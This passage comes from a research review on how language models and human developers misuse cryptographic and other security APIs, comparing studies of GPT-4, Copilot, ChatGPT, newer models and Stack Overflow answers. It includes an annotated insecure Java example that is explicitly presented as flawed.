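Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, found a benefit from copying. They gave 40 computer science students eight hours to write the registration function of a social network in Java, and recorded what the students copied and where it came from. Seventeen students copied code for storing passwords, and twelve of them submitted a secure solution, meaning one that at least hashed the passwords. None of the 23 students who didn't copy such code submitted a secure solution.

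That doesn't prove that copying is better than writing new code. The researchers had told half the students to store the passwords securely, and 14 of the 17 who copied came from that half. Many of the students who didn't copy never tried to protect the passwords, so they had no reason to look for an example. The study therefore mostly compares students who worked on password security with students who didn't. Still, it shows that inexperienced programmers who need a secure solution can often find one online and use it successfully.

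The quality of the students' code depended closely on where they got it. Nine of the 12 scored 6 out of a possible 7 for security, and they had used pages that recommended strong, current methods. The other three picked up faults from their sources:

- One took a setting of 1,000 repetitions from a 2013 tutorial, when NIST by then recommended 10,000.
- Another copied an example built on SHA-1, a weak choice for passwords.
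- A third combined code from four websites and left out the salt. One of his sources had a function that took a salt as input, but the page didn't show how to create one.

Two more students copied example code that stored passwords as plain text. One, who had been told to store passwords securely, then added a proper password-hashing library. The other hadn't been told to, and left the passwords in plain text.

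These results are compatible with the findings on certificates. Chen and colleagues found that 71% of the answers about hashing in their sample were secure, but only 30% of those about secure connections. The students also used other websites, so these percentages don't apply to them exactly, but a developer who copies password code probably has better examples to choose from than one who copies certificate code.

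The order of examples probably matters most for developers who aren't thinking about security, because they have no reason to read past the first snippet if it makes the error go away. The student who used the 2013 tutorial did read on. He skipped its first example, which used MD5, an old and fast hash function, and chose a slower method further down the page. A developer who asks an assistant for code may get only one example, with no alternatives to choose from.

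## Do models misuse security APIs in the same ways?

In September 2023, Mousavi and colleagues gave GPT-4, then the newest model in ChatGPT, 48 Java programming tasks. About 70% of the programs they examined contained API misuse. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the study still matters because later researchers have reused its tasks and its list of misuse types.

### Twenty types of misuse

The tasks cover five security APIs: Java's built-in libraries for cryptography and for secure connections, Google's OAuth library, and the Android APIs for fingerprint login and for detecting modified apps and phones. The team adapted 30 of the tasks from earlier experiments on human developers. Each task asks for a single security function and gives no hint about how to write it safely.

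The misuse rate among the examined programs was 62% for cryptography, 85% for secure connections and 100% for OAuth and fingerprint login. It was lowest for random number generation, at about 3%. The researchers found 20 types of misuse, all common in human-written software, and concluded that GPT-4 seems to replicate the patterns of real-world code.

That conclusion depends partly on where the list of types came from. In an earlier review, *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2023) had collected 69 studies on detecting misuse in software through a literature search from November 2022. They listed every kind of misuse these studies looked for and merged similar ones into 30 types. For the GPT-4 study, the team ran CryptoGuard on the cryptographic and connection code, checked its results by hand, and used the list from the review to judge the other APIs. This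 method counts a program as free of misuse unless it contains a known human mistake, so it would have missed any mistake that only models make.

The count also excludes some errors because the researchers first discarded programs that didn't compile or didn't use the intended API. A few of the discarded programs contained a familiar human error. When asked to derive a key from a password, GPT-4 sometimes used an ordinary hash function, which is the wrong mechanism. Other errors look less human, such as importing a nonexistent Google library called AndroidCheck.

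The list also has gaps. None of its 13 types for cryptography and connections covers encryption that fails to detect tampering. A program that encrypts in CBC mode with a random key and initialization vector therefore passes, even though an attacker could alter the message in transit. Several teams in the programming competition made this mistake.

### One program, six decisions

The Java function below derives a key from a password and uses it to encrypt text. It compiles, and a matching function could decrypt the result. The password and the initialization vector come from GPT-4 programs that Mousavi and colleagues published.

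```java
static byte[] encrypt(String text) throws Exception {
    char[] password = "MySecretPassword".toCharArray();               // 1
    byte[] salt = "12345678".getBytes();                              // 2
    int iterations = 500;                                             // 3
    byte[] key = SecretKeyFactory.getInstance("PBKDF2WithHmacSHA256") // 4
        .generateSecret(new PBEKeySpec(password, salt, iterations, 128))
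        .getEncoded();
    Cipher cipher = Cipher.getInstance("AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding");       // 5
    byte[] iv = "a557c8d9e0f1g2h3".getBytes();                        // 6
    cipher.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, new SecretKeySpec(key, "AES"),
        new IvParameterSpec(iv));
    return cipher.doFinal(text.getBytes("UTF-8"));
}
```

1. *Password.* This is a hardcoded secret. The password should come from the user or from protected storage.
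2. *Salt.* The program should generate a random salt for each password and store it with the output.
3. *Iterations.* Five hundred is below the study's minimum of 1,000, which is itself very low by current standards.
4. *Derivation algorithm.* PBKDF2 is a slow key-derivation function, so this choice is sound. A single pass of SHA-256 would also have produced a key of the right size, but not a safe one.
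5. *Cipher and mode.* AES in CBC mode passes the study's rules. ECB mode would not.
6. *Initialization vector.* The program should generate a new one for every message, and this one never changes.

The password, salt and number of iterations are all constant, so the key is constant too, even though it doesn't appear in the code. The function also has no protection against tampering, which a mode such as GCM would have added.

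GPT-4 got some of these decisions wrong far more often than others. The table counts only programs written for a task in which the decision came up:

| Decision | Unsafe choice | GPT-4 programs that made it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mode, when the task named none | ECB | 86 of 89 |
| Key, in CBC tasks | Constant or predictable | 77 of 86 |
| Initialization vector, in CBC tasks | Constant or predictable | 71 of 86 |
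| Salt, in key-derivation tasks | Constant or predictable | 57 of 69 |
| Password, in key-derivation tasks | Written into the code | 33 of 69 |
| Iterations, in key-derivation tasks | Fewer than 1,000 | 3 of 69 |

These counts aren't directly comparable with the rates for Android apps, because Egele and colleagues divided by all apps that used cryptography in any way. But comparing two mistakes within the same function is fair. Constant salts and too few iterations were about equally common in the Android apps, whereas unsafe salts outnumbered low iteration counts by 57 to 3 in GPT-4's programs. This may be because a program can safely reuse the iteration count from a good example but not the salt, which has to be new each time.

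### What newer models still get wrong

On the 36 cryptography and connection tasks, GPT-4 misused the API in about 66% of the examined programs. In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu and colleagues gave the same tasks to newer models and found misuse in 58.5% of valid programs from Llama-3.3-70B and 36.6% of those from GPT-5.5.

The mix of mistakes has also changed. GPT-4 chose keys that were too short in 65 of 168 programs for digital signatures and asymmetric encryption, which uses a public key to encrypt and a private key to decrypt. Neither of the newer models produced any detected misuse in these tasks. GPT-5.5 also had none in random number generation, but it still often failed at deriving keys, storing keys and opening secure connections. For six of the 12 functions, including symmetric encryption and certificate validation, all of Llama's valid programs contained misuse.

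The mistakes that went away mostly involve choices with a fixed right answer, such as a minimum key length. Those that remain tend to depend on something outside the program, such as a secret or the identity of a server. The experiment's set-up probably adds to them, because the prompt required a complete program in a single class with a main function for testing, and the easiest way to give such a program a password is to write one into the code. A developer might replace the password before release, but might also forget to do so.

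Checking for more types of flaw reveals mistakes that the Java studies could not detect. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) checked Python programs that seven models wrote for 150 cryptographic tasks, looking for 58 types of flaw, including encryption without tamper detection. When the prompts didn't mention security, 69% of GPT-5.1's programs and 90% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's had at least one flaw. The most common flaws were authentication failures, which include missing tamper detection. Mistakes with keys and initialization vectors were also frequent.

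The percentages are less reliable than this ranking. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the code, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers on about 86% of the sample they audited. Some of the 58 misuse types are also debatable, such as allowing only one signature algorithm or keeping a password in memory longer than necessary. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, one of the smallest models, had the lowest misuse rate (54%). Its code may really be safer, but its programs may also be shorter and contain less for GPT-4o to flag.

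Whether calling a function is a mistake can also depend on what the program uses it for. According to *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), weak cryptography in model output is mostly SHA-256 used where the program needed something stronger, such as PBKDF2. Human developers make this mistake too. The Java studies would miss it because they only count broken hash functions, such as MD5 and SHA-1.

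### Authenticated encryption in Rust

Rust's cryptographic libraries leave fewer decisions to the programmer than Java's older library does. Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder on two of them, one for AES-256-GCM and one for ChaCha20-Poly1305. Both ciphers encrypt a message and detect tampering. The programmer doesn't choose a mode, so can't select the insecure ECB mode by mistake, but each message needs a nonce, a "number used once". If a program uses a nonce twice with the same key, an attacker can learn how the two messages relate and may be able to forge others.

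The team used four prompt styles and requested ten programs for each combination of model, cipher and prompt, 240 in total. Only 56 (23%) compiled: 41 of 120 for AES-256-GCM and 15 of 120 for ChaCha20-Poly1305. The three models produced almost the same number of compiling programs, but all of GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's used AES-256-GCM, while 15 of Gemini's 18 used ChaCha20-Poly1305.

The most common compile error, at 41%, was a call to a function that doesn't exist. Some of these may instead have been incorrect calls to real functions. The researchers list `generate_nonce` among the invented functions, but one of their prompts recommends it and a program that compiled uses it.

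The researchers wrote their own analyser to look for cryptographic mistakes in the 56 programs that compiled, and checked its findings by hand:

- One program reused a nonce.
- One program had a hardcoded key, the text "an example very very secret key."
- In 32 programs, a failed encryption or decryption makes the program stop. An attacker who can send a damaged message could use this to shut down a service.

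The 32 programs account for the study's headline figure of 57% vulnerable. Stopping on an error is a weakness, but it isn't API misuse as defined here, because the program still refuses the damaged message. Counting only mistakes with the nonce or key gives a misuse rate of 2 in 56, or 3.6% (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 12.1%). Elsayed and colleagues describe nonce reuse as a systematic failure of all three models, but they found only one case, from Gemini.

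The low rate is encouraging, but the ten programs for a prompt may be close copies of each other because the models always picked the most probable token. The analyser also found only 14 of 18 known mistakes translated from a Java benchmark, and it overlooked keys that reached the cipher indirectly.

CodeQL did worse. It raised two alerts, both false and both in the same program. The program created an array of zeros and then filled it with random bytes, which is normal in Rust, but CodeQL flagged the zeros as a hardcoded value. Neither CodeQL nor the compiler warned about the reused nonce or the hardcoded key.

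The hardcoded key is the same mistake that Egele and colleagues found in many Android apps. The reused nonce is similar to a human mistake but not identical. The developer of the password manager wrote a constant initialization vector into the code. Gemini's program generated a fresh nonce with a secure random number generator, encrypted a message, and then used the same nonce again to demonstrate a second feature of the library. This is equally dangerous, but the program generated the first nonce correctly and failed to generate another for the second use. The prompt had also asked the model to explain, before writing any code, how to generate nonces securely.

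### Changing a model's choices from the inside

Researchers can record and alter the numbers inside a model, whereas they can't directly observe why a developer chose ECB. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) used this access to study and reduce API misuse, with a method they call CrypSteer.

The researchers started with 12,000 programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python, 300 for each combination of language and misuse category. The ten categories come mostly from the GPT-4 study. A model rewrote each program as a secure version and an unsafe version that differed in only one decision, such as whether to use SHA-256 or SHA-1. It did this in four code layouts, producing 48,000 matched pairs.

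A language model processes text in layers, and in each layer it represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The researchers fed each program to five models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. They took the vectors from one middle layer and averaged them over the program. For each pair they then subtracted the unsafe program's average from the secure one's:

*d* = *h*(secure) − *h*(unsafe)

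The result, *d*, is a repair vector, which records how the model's internal representation changes when somebody fixes the mistake. The team averaged these vectors over the four layouts, leaving one per original program.

They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.61 to 0.69, depending on the model, between repairs of the same misuse in different languages, but only 0.10 to 0.13 between repairs of different misuses in the same language. Replacing a constant salt in Java therefore looks much more like replacing one in Python than like fixing a different misuse in Java.

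The different repairs still had something in common. To find it, the team scaled every repair vector to length 1, because some kinds of repair produced vectors up to 22 times as long as others and would have dominated the result. They then found a small set of directions that best summarised all the repairs and, for each model, picked the one, *v*, that pointed the same way as the average repair in the most categories.

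To steer a model, they added this direction to its vector *h* each time it produced a token:

*h*′ = *h* + *ασv*

Here *σ* measures how widely the model's program vectors normally spread, and *α* sets the strength, with 1 as the standard setting. The prompt and the model's weights stay the same. Each model wrote 6,000 programs without steering and 6,000 with it. The table gives the share that were secure with respect to the misuse being tested, and the share that also passed checks for compiling and for using the library properly:

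| Model | Secure: before → after | Secure and valid: before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62.1% → 77.1% | 47.5% → 57.2% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 46.3% → 56.7% | 21.3% → 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.2% → 67.0% | 44.8% → 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 64.2% → 69.5% | 50.6% → 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 61.9% → 68.7% | 55.8% → 60.9% |

Steering improved security by 5.28 to 15.00 percentage points. The gain in usable secure programs was smaller, at 2.32 to 9.67 points, partly because steering made four of the five models produce fewer valid programs. Doubling the steering strength made the combined result worse than at the standard setting in four models.

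Steering in the opposite direction made the code less secure, and for Llama the secure share fell from 62% to 33%. The direction therefore has a causal effect on the choice. Since steering adds no new information about cryptography, the models must already have been able to write many of the safe versions they failed to produce. This is evidence that lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain their mistakes.

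It is less clear that the shared direction represents security. For keys, initialization vectors, salts and passwords, the repair replaces a constant with a value that is random or comes from outside the program. A direction that only discouraged constants would improve all four, but it wouldn't explain why Llama's share of programs with a sound hash function also rose, from 74% to 95%. Lu and colleagues recalculated the direction without the category they were testing, and it still helped every model. But when they left out salts, for example, the other three kinds of constant stayed in. Leaving out all four at once would be a better test.

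The experiment also can't show why the models tend to make unsafe choices. It used small models, and other models wrote all the programs in the matched pairs. Steering had limited effect on the most persistent mistake, obtaining a password unsafely. Only 14% to 37% of programs obtained one safely without steering, and the best model reached only 49% with it.

### Which human failures recur

Of the five types of human failure, models most clearly repeat the use of wrong parameters. ECB mode and constant keys, initialization vectors and salts appear in both human and model code. Short keys and outdated hash functions are less common in code from newer models.

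Models also omit required steps, as human developers do. None of the 76 GPT-4 programs that opened a secure socket turned on hostname verification. Gemini's reused nonce is the same kind of mistake.

Models also repeat the human mistake of not attempting a protection at all. The missing tamper detection in Python is one example. Another is that none of GPT-4's 47 programs for Google's OAuth library used the state parameter or PKCE.

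Whether models also make mistakes through misunderstanding is harder to judge. Their code can contain the same errors. All 27 of the GPT-4 programs that used the intended Java interface to validate certificates used it improperly, and most performed no checks at all. When a person writes an empty certificate check, the usual explanation is that she doesn't know what the check is for. That explanation may not fit GPT-4, because Mousavi and colleagues found cases in which it used MD5 in its code and recommended SHA-256 in the accompanying text. Some people also act against their own advice, but the participant who pasted in a snippet after calling it a very bad idea was running out of time.

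There is little evidence on whether models make slips, which are small programming errors in an otherwise sound approach, such as Libcloud's loose hostname pattern. The checklists contain few entries for such errors, so researchers would have found them mostly by luck. The studies also can't show mistakes that come from a program's history, like the temporary fix that may have reached Chase's customers, because the models write each program once and never revise it. An agent that works on the same code for days could well leave a similar fix in place.

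Models' calls to functions that don't exist have no clear counterpart among the human failures, perhaps because researchers study human code at a later stage. A developer who guesses a function's name gets a compiler error and fixes it before anyone studies the released app. The Stack Overflow questions that Nadi and colleagues read come from that earlier stage, and most of those developers couldn't work out how to call the library either.

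## Do models repeat the flaws of the human code they learned from?

Much of the insecure code that models write resembles insecure code written by humans, and people often explain this by saying that models reproduce flaws in their training data. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues were certain that GitHub Copilot, an early assistant trained on public code, had learned from exploitable programs. They gave Copilot 89 programming scenarios related to high-risk weaknesses, and about 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable.

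That figure describes an assistant from 2021 on deliberately risky tasks. The study also had no human programs for the same tasks to compare with Copilot's, so it can't show whether Copilot repeated human flaws.

### Copilot in the developer's place

In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) tested Copilot in situations where a developer had introduced a vulnerability. They collected 153 vulnerabilities from C and C++ projects, all of which developers had later repaired by changing a single place in one file. For each one, the researchers deleted the flawed lines and everything after them, asked Copilot to continue, and compared its top suggestion with the flawed and repaired versions. If the suggestion matched neither exactly, three programmers judged whether it was close to one of them, without knowing which version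 was which.

| Copilot's suggestion | Exact match | Close match | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The flawed code | 35 | 16 | 51 (33%) |
| The repaired code | 31 | 8 | 39 (25%) |
| Neither | – | – | 63 (41%) |

Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, but their sample can't support this because it contains only cases where a human had made a mistake. The human failure rate is 100% by design, so Copilot could only match or beat it. A second human developer in the same position would probably have avoided some of the flaws too. A fair comparison would also need cases where the original developer wrote safe code, since Copilot might introduce flaws there. The team looked only for the original flaw, so any of the suggestions could contain a different one.

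The study is more useful as evidence about copying. Copilot reproduced one of the two versions exactly in 66 cases (43%), and it may well have seen these public projects in training. But that training could lead it to reproduce either version, because each project had contained both. According to Asare and colleagues, GitHub's own research found that Copilot copied snippets of more than 150 characters only about 1% of the time. Copilot can also produce an exact match without copying if the rest of the file leaves few sensible ways to continue. The team found no definitive evidence of memorisation.

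The result depended strongly on the type of flaw. For poor input validation, Copilot reproduced the flawed code in some cases and the repaired code in none. In one case, the developer had left out a line that the repair later added, and Copilot also skipped it and went on to the next statement. Copilot did better with integer overflows and null pointers, where it produced the repaired code more often than the flawed code.

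### The same questions, answered twice

Unsafe snippets from Stack Overflow have ended up in released apps, so it matters whether an assistant is a safer place to ask. In *Just another copy and paste?*, Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024) asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) Stack Overflow questions about Java security and compared its code with the human answers. They started with the 1,429 answers that Chen and colleagues had labelled, and had 108 pairs of snippets left after removing everything that didn't compile.

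CodeQL found 248 vulnerabilities in ChatGPT's snippets and 302 in the human ones, but the lower total is only limited evidence that ChatGPT's code is more secure. More of ChatGPT's snippets had at least one vulnerability (87, compared with 83), and the number of vulnerabilities per snippet did not differ significantly (p = 0.25). The difference in the totals was significant (p = 0.02), but that test treats every alert as independent, and a single human snippet accounted for 24 alerts.

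ChatGPT made mostly the same kinds of mistake as the people on Stack Overflow, but usually in answer to different questions. CodeQL found 25 types of weakness, and 16 of them appeared in both ChatGPT's code and the human answers. Weak cryptographic algorithms were the most common type in both. But when Hamer and colleagues compared the two answers to each question, counting each type of vulnerability once per snippet, they found 274 distinct flaws, and only about a quarter appeared in both answers.

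Even a shared flaw may come from the prompt rather than the training data, because the prompt included the full text of each question, often with the asker's own code. Firouzi and Ghafari (2024) show how much the prompt can matter in *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*. They gave ChatGPT, again running on GPT-3.5, 100 questions about symmetric encryption in Java. Each came from a post that broke at least one of 13 rules, for example by using ECB mode or a constant key. Only three of ChatGPT's answers broke none of the rules. ChatGPT repeated almost all the violations in the questions, correcting five and adding four new ones.

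The prompt was the immediate source of those flaws. GPT-3.5 could often write a safer version. When the researchers asked for a "secure" solution, 42 of the answers broke no rule, and another 26 broke none after the researchers pointed to the offending line. Nearly all of the rest still used CBC mode, which the researchers counted as a violation because it doesn't detect tampering.

Human answerers behaved similarly. In a wider sample of 400 posts, 327 contained a violation, and only 17 had an accepted answer that fixed the problem or warned about it. When someone asks why their decryption fails, both people and models usually get the decryption working without addressing the security flaw.

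### Newer models and old answers

*Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (Rashidi, 2026) makes a similar comparison with more recent models. It covers 31 tasks, such as hashing passwords, querying a database and setting up an OAuth login, in several programming languages. The 117 human samples are the longest code blocks from Stack Overflow answers with a positive score. The 411 model samples come from nine open-weight models, which anyone can download. The study didn't test the leading commercial assistants. Rashidi asked the models for a complete solution and didn't mention security beyond what the task implied.

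Each task has a list of secure and insecure patterns, and a program searches the code for them:

score = (secure patterns found ÷ secure patterns listed) − (insecure patterns found ÷ insecure patterns listed)

For example, the password task has three secure patterns (a slow hash, a salt and a comparison that doesn't leak information through its timing) and one insecure pattern (a fast hash such as MD5). Code that uses a slow hash and a salt, but has neither the secure comparison nor a fast hash, scores 0.67.

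The models averaged 0.40 and the human answers 0.12. Every model with more than one sample beat the human average, with scores from 0.26 for Codestral to 0.62 for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The models' advantage is less consistent in the details. In the table, a token is a signed piece of text that a server issues at login and checks on later requests. An origin is a website whose pages may read an API's responses in a visitor's browser, and a wildcard allows every website.

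| Pattern | Human answers | Model programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Secure* | | |
| Slow password hash | 1 of 6 | 41 of 41 |
| Checks the token's signature | 13 of 20 | 41 of 43 |
| Checks whether the token has expired | 6 of 20 | 38 of 43 |
| *Insecure* | | |
| Hardcoded OAuth client secret | 0 of 20 | 29 of 80 |
| Hardcoded key for session cookies | 0 of 4 | 20 of 40 |
| Runs a command with user input through the system shell | 1 of 7 | 5 of 12 |
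| Fetches a user's URL without checking it | 0 of 2 | 6 of 12 |
| Wildcard origin | 6 of 24 | 13 of 41 |

The models did best where a well-known library function makes the code safe, and worse with secrets and with threats that the prompt didn't name. For example, one prompt asked only for a program that fetches URLs, but a program that fetches any URL a user supplies may let an attacker reach machines on the company's internal network.

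The figures show that models used wildcard origins more often overall than human answers did, although Rashidi writes the opposite. Human answers used them more often only in Python (4 of 8 answers, compared with 2 of 15 model programs). In JavaScript and Go, the models' rate was more than three times the human rate. The program that Rashidi prints as an example of a model restricting origins allows all of them.

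Other printed examples show mistakes in the scoring. One model-written program for uploading files saves each file under the name the user supplies, which could let an attacker write outside the intended folder. The task's list includes this pattern, yet Rashidi reports it in none of the 15 Python programs. A program that checks tokens hardcodes the signing key "your-secret-key", but that task's list doesn't include hardcoded secrets. The models' lead on token checks is probably real, but their code for that task is less safe than the score suggests.

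A larger problem is that the two kinds of sample differ so much. The models' programs average 50 lines and the human answers 14. A simple classifier could tell them apart 93% of the time, mainly from features such as length and the number of imports. Always guessing "model" would have been right 78% of the time. A short fragment often matches no pattern. Of the six human answers on passwords, one used a slow hash and one used a weak hash, so at least four used neither and may have dealt with another part of the problem.

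This doesn't always favour the models, because a fragment that does nothing for security can score higher than a program that gets most of it right. All three human answers about session cookies in Python matched nothing and scored 0. The models usually set at least some of the flags that protect a cookie, but 11 of their 14 programs had a hardcoded key, and their average score was −0.14.

Ten of the 31 tasks have no human sample, including the design of a web page, where features such as a flexible layout count towards the "security" score. These gaps make little difference to the comparison. Weighting the models' results to match the mix of tasks in the human sample raises their score slightly, to about 0.43. The models scored higher than the humans on 16 of the 21 tasks that have samples from both.

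The age of the human answers matters more. Two of the printed examples are written in Python 2, which the language's developers stopped supporting in 2020. Old answers still turn up in searches, so it is fair to include them when asking where a developer should look for code today. But using them to judge whether models make fewer mistakes than people is unfair, since a developer answering today might well recommend a slow password hash too.

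### Half a million functions

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, avoided the problem of comparing fragments with whole programs. They took 507,044 Python and Java functions from about 17,000 GitHub projects and gave the description and first line of each function to GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, so every human function has three model-written counterparts. They then ran Semgrep on both the human and the model-written functions.

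In Python, Semgrep flagged 5.6% of the human-written functions, 5.7% of Qwen's, and 8.0% of both GPT-3.5's and DeepSeek's. The gap was larger in Java, where it flagged 3.0% of the human-written functions, 6.1% of Qwen's, 8.2% of GPT-3.5's and 19.6% of DeepSeek's.

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, added 280,518 functions in C, for which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B replaced GPT-3.5. They also filled in some figures that the earlier paper had shown as zero because the weakness wasn't among that author's ten most common. The table gives the number of alerts for some of the main weakness types:

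| Weakness | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Python** | | | | |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 2,243 | 13,419 | 10,908 | 7,318 |
| Unsafe XML parsing (CWE-611) | 267 | 4,587 | 6,372 | 3,521 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 1,152 | 1,294 | 1,305 | 1,179 |
| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | 1,097 | 1,626 | 1,668 | 1,148 |
| No check for unusual conditions (CWE-754) | 13,157 | 1,539 | 528 | 8,214 |
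| **Java** | | | | |
| Sensitive data in logs (CWE-532) | 3,736 | 6,915 | 30,031 | 9,271 |
| Hardcoded credentials (CWE-798) | 784 | 1,737 | 5,199 | 901 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 14 | 2,886 | 3,738 | 4 |
| **C** | | | | |
| Buffer overflow (CWE-120) | 29,164 | 22,454 | 16,786 | 14,231 |
| Race condition (CWE-362) | 3,089 | 5,231 | 6,593 | 3,739 |

The models' alerts match the human ones for some weakness types but not others. If models simply reproduced the flaws in public code, their alerts should be spread across weakness types much as the human ones are. The humans and all three models have nearly equal numbers of alerts for SQL injection in Python, but the alerts for command injection and XML parsing don't match at all. The models also differ from one another. In Java path traversal, Qwen does as well as the humans, while the other two models have thousands of alerts.

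Improta and colleagues think it plausible that the models had seen many of these human functions in training. They point out that memorisation would have made the model code more like the human code. The large differences are therefore good evidence that the models weren't mainly reproducing the original functions, though they could still have learned the same flaws from other code.

Part of the gap may come from the study's design. A developer can call a helper function elsewhere in the project to run a command or read an XML file. A model that sees only a description has to write the risky call itself, and Semgrep then flags the model's function but not the human's. Semgrep's alerts are also not confirmed vulnerabilities, and they are often wrong.

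C looks like an exception because the models' code drew fewer serious alerts than human code, but only gpt-oss's drew fewer per line. Semgrep raised 13,565 alerts at its two highest severity levels on the human C code, compared with 5,941 for gpt-oss, 6,580 for Qwen and 11,491 for DeepSeek. The human functions were about twice as long as those from gpt-oss and Qwen, and nearly four times as long as DeepSeek's. Per thousand lines, there were roughly 1.8 of these alerts for humans, 1.5 for gpt-oss, 1.9 for Qwen and 5.8 for DeepSeek. The count per function would be the right measure if the shorter versions did the same job, but Improta and colleagues suspect that they leave out error handling and unusual cases, and nobody tested whether the functions worked.

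The same team tried a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks, and Semgrep flagged 30.2% of its functions and 22.7% of the human ones. The gap was clearest in Python, where Semgrep flagged 28.0% of Claude's functions and 15.5% of the human ones, and was not significant in Java. Claude's functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, so short code can't explain the difference. Command injection was again more common in the model's Python code, which had 26 alerts compared with 8 in the human code.

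The choice of tasks makes the newer model look worse than it would on ordinary work. Improta and colleagues selected tasks on which at least two of the older models had shown the same kind of defect or weakness, but did not require the human version to have any flaw. The result shows that a model from May 2026 still had trouble where its predecessors did, but the gap between Claude and human developers could be quite different on typical code.

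### Copying, old habits and complete programs

A model might share a flaw with human code for at least three reasons. It may copy a training example. It may have learned a practice that was normal when people wrote the training code but is now outdated. Or it may introduce the flaw by filling a gap that a human answer would leave open, because it has to produce a complete program that runs.

The training data certainly has some influence. Cotroneo and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing low-quality functions from the training data improved the code a model generated. But copying individual examples explains little of the evidence above. Only about a quarter of the flaws in Hamer and colleagues' pairs were the same, and the models' code in the GitHub comparison contained far more of some weaknesses than the human functions did. It seems more likely that models learn a common way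 of doing something, such as running a command through the shell, and then use it more consistently than people do.

Outdated habits explain the flaws in older models' code better than those in newer models' code. Cotroneo and colleagues cite work that found that model code often did not use modern security practices, particularly in Java and C++. In Rashidi's study, by contrast, all 41 password programs used a slow hash, and the outdated advice came from the human answers. That fits the decline of short keys and outdated hash functions in newer models' code. The problem could return whenever security recommendations change after a model's training ends.

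The Copilot study only partly supports this explanation. Asare and colleagues state in their summary that Copilot was more likely to write vulnerable code for older vulnerabilities. Their figures show a slightly different pattern. Between vulnerabilities published in 2017 and those from 2019, the share of suggestions that matched the flawed code barely changed, from 31% to 34%, while the share that matched the repaired code rose from 16% to 41%.

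Hardcoded secrets are the best evidence for the third explanation. When Rashidi's task was to load an API key, all 12 model programs read it from the program's environment or a secret store, as recommended. When the task was an OAuth login, 29 of 80 programs had a client secret written into the code. The models could evidently produce the safe version, but when the secret was only a detail of the request, they often filled in a placeholder to make the program complete.

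Hamer and colleagues found more hardcoded credentials in ChatGPT's code than in human code (36 cases compared with 20, p = 0.03), in a study where both sets of snippets had to compile. This partly answers the objection that human fragments have no room for a secret, so comparing them with model output shows nothing about the models. The result is only suggestive, because the team tested 25 weakness types and about one would reach p < 0.05 by chance.

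It is also unclear whether models tend to write complete programs on their own or because researchers ask for them. Rashidi asked for a complete solution, Hamer and colleagues for code that compiles, and Mousavi and colleagues for a full program with a main function. A developer who asks an assistant to add a login to an existing project may get fewer placeholders, because the project already has a place to store secrets.

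Completeness can't be the whole explanation either. For the session-cookie task, Rashidi found a hardcoded key in 11 of 14 Python programs and 8 of 14 JavaScript programs, but in only 1 of 12 Go programs, even though a complete Go program also needs a key. The search pattern may have missed the usual way of writing a key in Go. If it didn't, the most likely reason is that training examples in the three languages handle keys differently. In that case, the request leaves a gap where the key should go, and the training data influences what the model puts there.

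Rashidi also blames the missing URL checks on the pressure for completeness, which is less convincing, because a program needs some key to run but can run without checking a URL. A simpler explanation is that nobody asked for the check and no test would fail without it. Human developers, including many of the programming-contest teams, leave out protections for the same reason.

If that is right, models should do better when told there is a problem. In a separate experiment, Rashidi gave the models 21 short programs, each with one well-known vulnerability, and asked them to fix it. A repair counted as successful only if it replaced the insecure pattern with an expected secure one. Of 131 repairs, 101 (77%) succeeded, and the rate for individual models ranged from 52% to 90%.

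In another 16% of the repairs, the insecure pattern disappeared but the expected defence was missing. Rashidi gives the example of a program that stopped using MD5 but now stores passwords as plain text. A static analyser that searches only for MD5 would pass it. Some of these cases may be sound repairs that the search pattern didn't match, so the share of half-finished repairs could be below 16%.

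Success varied widely by type of vulnerability. The models repaired 27 of 28 programs with SQL injection and all 12 with a weak random number generator. They repaired only 2 of 7 Python programs that let an attacker read files outside the intended folder, and none of the 3 that could redirect a user to an attacker's website. Rashidi's explanation is that replacing one library call with another is easier than adding a check the original code never had. That fits most, but not all, of the results. MD5 password hashing has standard replacements, but only 13 of 21 repairs succeeded. Safely fetching a URL supplied by a user requires a new check, yet the models managed it in 4 of 5 attempts.

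## Do developers write less secure code when an assistant helps them?

A developer can edit or reject an assistant's suggestions, so a flaw in a model's output may never reach the finished program. Sandoval (2026), in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, points out that people easily confuse the claim that assistants generate insecure code with the claim that they make developers ship more of it. Studies of model output can support only the first claim. To test the second, researchers need to have people write real code for a task where security mistakes are likely, and compare them with a control group working without the assistant.

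### Three experiments with early assistants

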